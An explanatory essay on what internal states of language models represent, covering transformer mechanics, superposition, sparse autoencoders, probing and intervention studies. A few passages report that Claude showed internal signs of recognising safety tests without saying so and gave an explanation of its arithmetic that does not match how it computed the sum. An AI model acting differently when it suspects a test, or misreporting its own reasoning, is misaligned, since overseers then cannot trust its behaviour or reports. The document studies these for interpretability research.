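# Representing and communicating concept content in artificial agents

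## Concepts, content and the inside of a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers routinely describe as standing for things such as the state of Texas, a rhyme the model has not yet written, or the possibility that a conversation is a test. Whether these descriptions are correct is partly an engineering question, but it is also a version of the old philosophical problem of how any physical state, in a brain or a machine, comes to be about something else.

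People act on findings about what a model's internal states represent. Auditors at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, want to know whether those states represent a safety test as a test, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that a model recognised tests even when it wrote nothing about them being tests.

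### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the item that does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle is about or presents as being so. In a printed map of a coast, the ink lines are the vehicle and the coastline is the content. A chemist could analyse the ink completely without learning anything about the coast. A map on a phone can have the same content as the printed one, even though its vehicle is very different.

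Maps can also be wrong. If the surveyor drew a bay where there is a headland, the lines still depict a bay, which is why the map is false rather than meaningless. A state misrepresents when its content is false of the situation or does not fit it. *Mental Representation* (Martínez 2025) lists room for error among the constraints that a theory of representation must respect, and the map fits the other constraints on the list too. Representation runs one way, since the coast does not represent the map. A map can show an island that does not exist. It also shows the distant coast rather than a nearer link in the chain that produced it, such as the surveyor's notebook.

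The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher who works on minds and brains, applies the distinction between contents and vehicles to neural networks. In an image classifier, the contents might include dog heads and fur, and the vehicles are whatever parts or patterns of activity in the network represent them. The post criticizes the use of "feature" for both in interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs. For example, one influential paper describes features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but also mentions "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs.

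Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that using "feature" for both contents and vehicles hides two separate lines of research. One is about which contents a model learns to represent, for instance whether it represents causal facts about the world or only the statistics of words. The other is about whether the vehicles are single neurons or patterns spread over many. It is less confusing to keep "feature" for a component of the network's activity that researchers propose as the vehicle of one concept. A reader of the forum post replied that the old habit may be too established to stop, which is probably right, so readers of this literature have to check which sense is meant each time.

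### What a concept adds

Martínez distinguishes the concept *dog*, whose content is dogs or the property of being a dog, from a complete content, such as that a cab is approaching. A concept, in this sense, is a reusable way of representing a kind such as bridges, an individual such as Texas, or a property such as greenness. It is like a small cross that stands for a church in a map's legend, which the mapmaker can use wherever there is a church. The cross in the legend is neither true nor false, but a cross at a particular spot on the map indicates that a church is there, which can be false.

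The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts" but reports much debate about what kind of thing they are. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, takes a concept to be a type of mental representation that refers to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine in deliberate conscious thought. Many theorists make the ability to recombine concepts a strict condition, so that anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce must also be able to think that Bryce loves Anji. For artificial agents, requiring conscious thought would settle too much in advance, and the definition can drop that requirement without harm while keeping recombination.

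Shea also distinguishes a concept from the information a thinker stores with it. Someone's concept of Paris gives access to the memory that Paris is the capital of France, and perhaps to an image of the Eiffel Tower. Psychologists once hoped to find a single body of information behind each concept. They proposed definitions, then lists of typical properties, remembered examples and small causal theories, but in experiments, people drew on different kinds of information at different times while using the same concept. So a researcher who finds a lot of bridge-related information in a network has not yet found one reusable state that stands for bridges.

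### How a language model works

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model follows the same general steps to get from any prompt to the next word.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but the program splits words in other languages more. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), shows a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. The program then looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token and combines it with information about the token's position. In the original transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, each vector had 512 numbers.

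These vectors pass up through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feedforward network then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. If *x* is the vector that enters a layer at some position, the vector that leaves is

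*x* + *a* + *f*,

where *a* is the contribution of attention and *f* is what the feedforward network computes from *x* + *a*. (A rescaling step comes before each part.) Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it, and its length never changes, so something that an early layer adds at "Dallas" is still available to much later layers.

Attention is a weighted sum. The layer computes a query vector *q* from the current position. It also computes a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ from each position *j* up to and including the current one. The score for position *j* is *q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*, where *d* is the number of components in each key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights *α*ⱼ that add up to one, and the output is Σ *α*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and merges their results into *a*.

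An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position, and researchers mostly look for vehicles in activations. The same word produces different activations in different contexts. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", in which "it" refers to the chicken but would refer to the road if "tired" were replaced with "wide". A model that processes text from left to right reaches "it" before "tired" or "wide", so the activation at "it" may contain information about both the chicken and the road.

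After the last layer, a matrix converts the last position's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

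All the matrices in this process consist of parameters, which are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. A prompt changes the activations but not the parameters (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Any lasting capacity a model has to represent Texas therefore lies in its parameters, while each instance of it representing Texas is an event in its activations.

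Training comes in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token throughout a large body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B). After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens more probable. No one specifies which concepts the model should form, but predicting well requires many kinds of information, as Jurafsky and Martin illustrate with "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is".

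Developers then fine-tune the model. In instruction tuning, they continue training on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. In preference training, they use feedback on the model's answers to adjust its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, often with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Many models are also trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rewards for correct solutions.

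Researchers have not settled how much these later stages change what internal states represent. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) argues that training on feedback controls a model's output without much altering its internal representation. His reason is that early GPT models had similar semantic abilities before developers added such training. This evidence is behavioural and comes from older models, so it supports few conclusions about systems that have had long reinforcement learning. The argument also faces a difficulty in principle. One family of theories holds that content depends partly on what training selected a state to do. If so, a stage that rewards new uses of a state might change its content even if the model's numerical values hardly change.

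### Three questions about one state

Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features, which they labelled "Texas", between "Dallas" and "Austin" in the model's computation. They found it in a simplified copy of the model, built to be easier to interpret, and then tested it by intervention, changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left another group, for saying the name of a capital, largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Something in the middle of the computation plainly affects the answer. Calling it "Texas" raises three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

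A concept's vehicle, meaning whatever in the system carries it, could be, for example, a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations or a pattern across several layers. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand, so they partly chose the boundaries of their "Texas" vehicle.

The swap fits the content *Texas*, but it also fits the word "Texas", the state whose capital is Austin, or a bundle of topics that tend to turn up near Dallas in print. A theory of content explains what makes an internal state carry one of these contents rather than another. Appealing to causes alone is not enough. As Martínez explains, if an internal state's content were whatever causes it, a state produced by both a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp would have the content "red wall, or white wall in red light", and it could never be mistaken. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The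 Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related complaint about machine learning, where "representation" usually means any useful internal encoding. Engineers can work with that sense, but it leaves open what fixes the content, and on most philosophical accounts a state that merely tracks something does not represent it.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a finding whose interpretation depends on which content we assign to an internal state. Claude declines to answer by default. A feature for "known entities" switches this default off for a famous name such as Michael Jordan, and the model answers. For the unknown "Michael Batkin", it declines. Sometimes the feature becomes active for a name that the model recognises but has no further information about, and the model makes something up. The same activations can then be read in two ways. If the state's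 content is *someone I have facts about*, the network contains a misrepresentation. If its content is only *familiar name*, the state is accurate and the error is in how later layers use it.

When a researcher labels a model's internal state "Texas" on a diagram, readers interpret the label using their own concept of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their labels are very rough and miss considerable detail. According to one view that Shea reports, communication succeeds when both sides have thoughts with the same referent and share some of the information that matters in the context. A label could lead readers to think of the right referent without giving them that information. For example, they may assume that the internal state would also help the model name the states that border Texas, but the swap tested only its role in naming capitals.

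### Three bearers of content

A claim about what a model represents may be based on its internal states, on the text it writes for users, or on a separate tool's written description of its internal states, and these sources can support different conclusions.

Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. The content of this explanation is clear, but it doesn't match the process that produced the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without such help.

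Tool-written descriptions are newer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Such a description is about the model's state and, indirectly, about whatever that state represents. It can therefore misreport the state, or accurately report a state that is itself mistaken. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned a user whose first language was "really" Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data, where prompts had been translated into English but the responses had been left in the foreign language. If one of those users was in fact a native English speaker, the description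 was true but the state it described was false, though the reply in Russian may still have been sound advice. In another case, the tool quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it, which is more likely an error in the description than in the model's state.

The figures on test awareness come from this third bearer. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic found signs of awareness in the tool's descriptions 16% of the time, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to let their data be used for training. These percentages are based on descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to compare them with,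 because nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly. They instead check whether the figures change as expected, and find that rewriting a test to look more realistic lowers the measured awareness. This is fair evidence that the tool detects some difference between tests and ordinary use, but that difference could be the content *this is a test* or merely *this prompt looks artificial*.

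## What in a network carries a concept

The "Texas" vehicle in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a set of features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped by hand. A simpler candidate is the neuron, a unit in a layer's feedforward network that outputs a single number. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could identify a model's concepts by examining its neurons one at a time.

Some neurons respond mainly to one recognisable property. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, many early neurons respond to curves. In large language models, however, such neurons are rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Many are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Neurons also differ between networks that have learned the same things. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon,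 Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 artificial features, from different random starting values. The two networks in each pair spread their shared features over their neurons differently, and almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network.

There is even less reason to look at single components of the residual stream. If an engineer rotated all the vectors in it and applied the opposite rotation to the weights that read them, the model would behave approximately as before, though every component would have a different value.

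### Directions

A direction in activation space survives such a rotation because it turns with everything else. The idea that directions carry concepts goes back to work on word vectors, which found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" was close to the vector for "queen".

The linear representation hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues state it, combines two claims. The first is decomposability: a network's activations consist of features that one can understand independently of each other. The second is linearity: each feature *i* has its own direction *w*ᵢ, and when the features are present with strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the activation is

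*h* = *s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + …

Only this last step is linear. Under the hypothesis, whether a passage is about a bridge can depend on its words in a very complicated way, as long as the network adds the result to the activation as a multiple of a fixed vector. There is good reason to expect this, since a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs and can pick out a direction in one step.

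The hypothesis does not specify which directions matter or how many there are. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property, yields a direction, but only for a property the researcher chose in advance.

### Three features in two dimensions

A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs more concepts than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

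*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−½, √3/2), *w*₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose the three features stand for bridges, rhymes and Texas, and only the bridge feature is present, with strength 1. The activation is then (1, 0), and its dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two unwanted values are interference. A ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves 1, 0 and 0, the actual strengths of the three features.

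The readings become inaccurate when features occur together. With bridges and rhymes both present, the activation is (½, √3/2), and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half strength. With all three present, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if none were present.

How much this matters depends on how often features are present together. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, two or more coincide in about 1% of the cases where any is present, compared with 57% if each is present half the time. Sparse features can therefore share dimensions with little interference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) treats this arrangement as a form of compression that loses some information. Each feature in the triangle gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds, of a dimension by the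 measure in *Spectral Superposition* (2026).

Small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Spaces with many dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

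This shows that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular feature directions would also produce them if the directions didn't line up with the neurons. Their survey also shows that what a network can store depends on the readout. When two sparse features share one dimension, a readout with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

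### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, researchers need to find that set, usually without knowing any of its members. A sparse autoencoder learns a candidate set, which researchers call a dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, it first computes a strength for each feature from the activation *x*:

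*f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*e*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ).

Here *e*ᵢ is a learned vector that detects the feature and *b*ᵢ is a learned number that sets how strong the evidence must be before the feature becomes active. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)*d*ᵢ,

where *c* is a constant vector and *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction, the proposed vehicle. Training minimises the average over many activations of

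‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)‖*d*ᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. Without the factor ‖*d*ᵢ‖, the length of the direction, training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. A common variant, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features at each position.

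Neither term refers to meaning or to what the model later does with the activation. Training therefore doesn't optimize for a match between features and concepts, and any match has to be discovered by examining the result.

Templeton and colleagues trained three of these autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In a random sample of features from the smallest autoencoder, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so most of them did not simply duplicate individual neurons.

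The best-known of these features is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. It responded to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. It also activated, more weakly, on other bridges and tourist attractions. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For 24 hours in 2024, Anthropic hosted an online version of the model with this feature amplified (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*).

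The demonstration is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes about. It is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily uses the direction, because the activation never reaches ten times its maximum without intervention. Templeton and colleagues also found it much easier to check that the bridge was present when the feature was active than to check that the feature was active whenever the bridge was present.

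### Concepts that need more than one direction

The days of the week repeat, so a circle represents their order better than a straight line does. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier finding by Engels and colleagues that a cluster of features in GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, traces out a cycle for the names of the days. In an idealised version, the seven days would sit evenly around a circle, and moving to the next day would be a turn of about 51 degrees. Each day would have a direction, but their order would depend on the whole arrangement, so the concept *day of the week* would most naturally be carried by a circle in a plane.

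An autoencoder has to approximate such a shape with straight directions, and there may be several equally good ways to do so. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, suggest that two autoencoders could therefore learn different features from the same model. This is one of several reasons to ask whether features are units the model itself uses.

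### Features that split

Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, two in its place in the middle one, and eleven in the largest. This need not be a problem, since a small map that shows a town and a larger one that shows its streets can both be accurate. The dictionaries are also incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary.

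Leask and colleagues tested whether larger autoencoders would eventually give a unique and complete list of features that do not break down any further. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction because they added information it lacked, while others made it worse because they duplicated what was already there. Some of these duplicates resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's features, as if the larger one had merged them.

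They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It decomposed a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The sparsity penalty helps explain why an autoencoder merges concepts into one feature. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions. A small dictionary might contain those six, but a large one has room for a feature for each of the nine combinations. To reconstruct "blue" plus "square", each with strength 1, two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single "blue square" feature incurs only √2λ, about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged feature even if the model represents colour and shape separately. This problem is more serious than the one illustrated by the street map, because the larger dictionary's features may be products of the sparsity penalty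 instead of finer detail in the model.

### Features that change with the seed

If autoencoders found a model's own units, changing the random seed, which sets the values from which training starts, should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, and then matched their features. They counted two features as shared if both their detecting vectors and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical). For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of eight others. Some of these unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions.

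Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared features by direction alone. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often.

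As a group, the unstable features occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, and that part was similar across seeds. To show how this could arise, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also recovered the plane containing the 20, but many different sets of directions can span the same plane, and the 20 features themselves reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

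This reply helps, but less than it may seem to. The shared region in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, which is far too big to be the vehicle of one concept. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) is evidence against the stable features being chance near-matches within such a region. Across three seeds on Pythia-70m, stable features and their counterparts tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next most similar feature. But the share of features that were stable depended heavily on how many features per token the researchers set the autoencoder to keep: 64% were stable with 64 features per token, 56% with 128 and 3%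 with 256. At 256, many features never became active, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

Stability is a better sign that a feature carries a concept than a convincing description is. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random, untrained parameters, the stable features largely disappeared, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well.

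### A test for false discoveries

Someone who checks thousands of features against one property will find some that match by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method for this problem to the 512 most active features in a Pythia-70M dictionary, using 4,096 samples from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method makes a decoy for each feature, with matching correlations but no information of its own about the label. A classifier receives both, and a feature passes only if its weight exceeds its decoy's by a set margin. 129 features passed with a margin chosen so that, on average, at most 10% of discoveries should be false.

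For the other 75% of features, failing the test means only that the data did not establish a link to sentiment. Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that they are noise or spurious correlations, since a feature for French text or for commas could be a good unit of the model and still be unrelated to whether a reviewer liked a film. The 10% guarantee also relies on approximating the features' activity with a bell-shaped distribution, which is a rough fit for quantities that are mostly zero. Still, the result is a useful warning against calling something a "sentiment feature" just because it is often active in angry reviews.

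### Two ways to be wrong about a feature

Anyone who says that a feature means X has picked out a vehicle and given it a content, and either step can go wrong.

A network may have no single reusable state that carries a given concept. If "Einstein" exists only as a merged entry in a large feature dictionary, the model could represent a scientist, Germany and fame without having one such state for Einstein. Amplifying the feature would not show that the entry is merged, since adding the three real directions at once should also make the model write about Einstein. Retraining the dictionary with other seeds and sizes is a better check.

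Researchers may also correctly identify a feature that carries a concept but mislabel the concept. One Claude 3 Sonnet feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program, which suggests the label "typo". Templeton and colleagues found that it was not active on the same misspelling in English prose, but was active on division by zero and on bugs in other programming languages. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. Even a feature that reappears with every seed could be mislabelled in this way.

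Claims about groups of features, such as the "Texas" group, are less prone to the first mistake, because a group can survive when its members split. But the content of a group is vaguer. If a region covers all of San Francisco, it doesn't show whether the model is representing the bridge or the city. For theories that tie a state's content to what training selected it to do, it also matters which training produced the state. A direction that appears in only one dictionary may be a product of the autoencoder's training, in which case the model's own training never selected it for anything.

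## From carrying information to representing to believing

A feature can reappear with every seed and match its label well, yet have no effect on what the model does next. Researchers make three distinct claims about internal states. A state carries information about X if someone could predict X from it, as smoke carries information about fire. It represents X if the system also uses it to stand for X and it can be wrong about X. It belongs to a belief or a goal if its content is a whole proposition, such as that Dallas is in Texas, and it plays the right role in what the system does.

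### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry information about grammatical number. She labels the subjects of many sentences as singular or plural, runs the model on the sentences and records the activation *h* at one layer and position. A linear probe computes a score *w*·*h* + *b* for each label, with a separate *w* and *b* for each, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the probe, but not the model, to minimise the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gives the correct label. If *p* is 0.9 for a sentence, the loss on that sentence is about 0.15 bits, and if *p* is 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. The researcher then measures the loss on sentences the probe was not trained on.

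The philosopher Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains what a low loss establishes. The mutual information between a property *Z* and the activations is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

which is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so *H*(*Z*) minus the loss is a minimum for the information present. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and an expected loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits. A probe that fails establishes nothing, because a better one might succeed.

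In a well-known experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) recounts that probes then recovered whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%.

### What the probe may have learned for itself

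Goldstein and Levinstein also describe how such a result could mislead. Othello-GPT's activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe could have learned from its labelled examples how to compute the board position from them. The activations would still carry information about the board, since the moves determine the position, but the model would never have computed that position.

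Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an older language model, and assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, ELMo had not learned them, so a probe could score well only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

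| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe, but this means very little because the network could also memorise nonsense almost perfectly. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such networks, did not reliably help.

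Even a probe that doesn't memorise much can rely on a correlated property, such as the word's identity, which is often enough to predict its part of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make words easier to identify, in which case the small difference in accuracy is weak evidence of where the model handles grammar.

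The control task also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in English, whereas in the control task it always has the same label. A probe can therefore do well on the control task by pure memorisation, and a gap between the two scores partly reflects how different the tasks are. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly one could transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, counting the probe's complexity as well. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, low selectivity means that researchers cannot tell what the probe relied on. It doesn't show that the information is missing.

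A good control targets the specific confound researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of about 0.28 for the Llama model and 0.26 for the Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position alone cannot explain that margin, though some other correlated property might.

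### Use and error

Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks that different theories can share, not as a definition.

To test for use, a researcher changes the activation and looks at the output. The change should make probes for the property less certain while barely affecting the predictions of probes for other properties. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers process an activation, so Harding treats successful probes as stand-ins for them and requires the change to work for every plausible stand-in. In practice, this means training several probes. The control tasks help here too, because a probe that memorises arbitrary labels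 is a poor stand-in for the later layers, which are unlikely to work that way.

The output must also get worse in a way that reflects the missing information. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50–50, the model was using that information. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its prediction may be worse, but it still favors the singular verb.

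Harding's test for misrepresentation repairs an activation instead of damaging it. Suppose BERT, a language model from Google, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activation so that the probes classify the word as a noun, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the model becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. If it does, the original activation misrepresented the word rather than carrying no information about it.

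*Representation in large language models* (2025) disagrees with two parts of this account. It objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can support success in a particular domain. For example, a navigator who pictures the stars as points on a turning sphere can still find north. This is a good objection to treating better performance as the sign of a corrected error, since correcting the navigator's picture would not improve the steering. But the picture is still false, so the objection gives no reason to stop requiring that a representation can be wrong.

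### Removing one property without another

It is hard to change the information an activation carries about one property without changing anything else it carries. Harding makes this point about iterative null-space projection, a method for deleting information about a property from activations. The method trains a linear probe to predict the property, then projects every activation onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors that don't affect its scores. It repeats this with a new probe trained on the projected activations until linear probes can no longer predict the property.

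In one of Harding's examples, BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". A researcher thinks that BERT uses the nouns' grammatical number, but the choice also depends on the sentence's structure, which makes "man" the subject. Suppose that number has the direction (1, 0), structure has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 1). Its dot product with each direction is 2. Deleting the number component leaves (0, 1), which has a dot product of 0 with the number direction, but only 0.8 with the structure direction. If BERT now chooses between the verbs at random, the loss of either kind of information could be the reason.

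Harding concludes that there is "no reason to think" the method leaves other properties unchanged. The method could still separate a proposed content from a confounding one if their directions were at right angles, because the projection would then delete one and preserve the other. But some directions must overlap when there are more properties than dimensions, as there are under superposition. The method also makes the probe completely uncertain, when a smaller change would be enough for the test. Yet it can also remove too little, since a non-linear probe may still recover the property afterwards.

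Harding accepts that the method gives coarse evidence of use. Researchers can improve on it by comparing the effect with that of deleting a random subspace of the same size, or by choosing sentences that have one of the two properties without the other. They can also adjust the activation gradually while penalizing any change in what probes for the other properties predict. But if two properties always occurred together in training, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

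### Texas and California

The Dallas experiment does well on the criterion of use. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is the sort of specific, predictable change that Harding asks for, since the new answer matched the inserted features. If they had only damaged the "Texas" features, a drop in the probability of "Austin" could have had many causes. The change to "Sacramento" suggests that one part of the network supplies a state and another part finds the capital of whatever state it receives.

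Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model uses a shortcut around "Texas", from the "Dallas" features directly to the features for saying "Austin". The prompt still mentioned Dallas after the swap, so the inserted features must have outweighed the shortcut's effect.

The experiment is less informative about error, because the researchers produced the mistake themselves. Harding objects that methods that copy activations from a second input assume the model represented that input correctly. This assumption is reasonable for a prompt about Oakland, but a more direct test would start with a mistake the model made on its own. If the model gave the wrong capital for some little-known town while features for the wrong state were active, replacing them with features for the right state should correct the answer.

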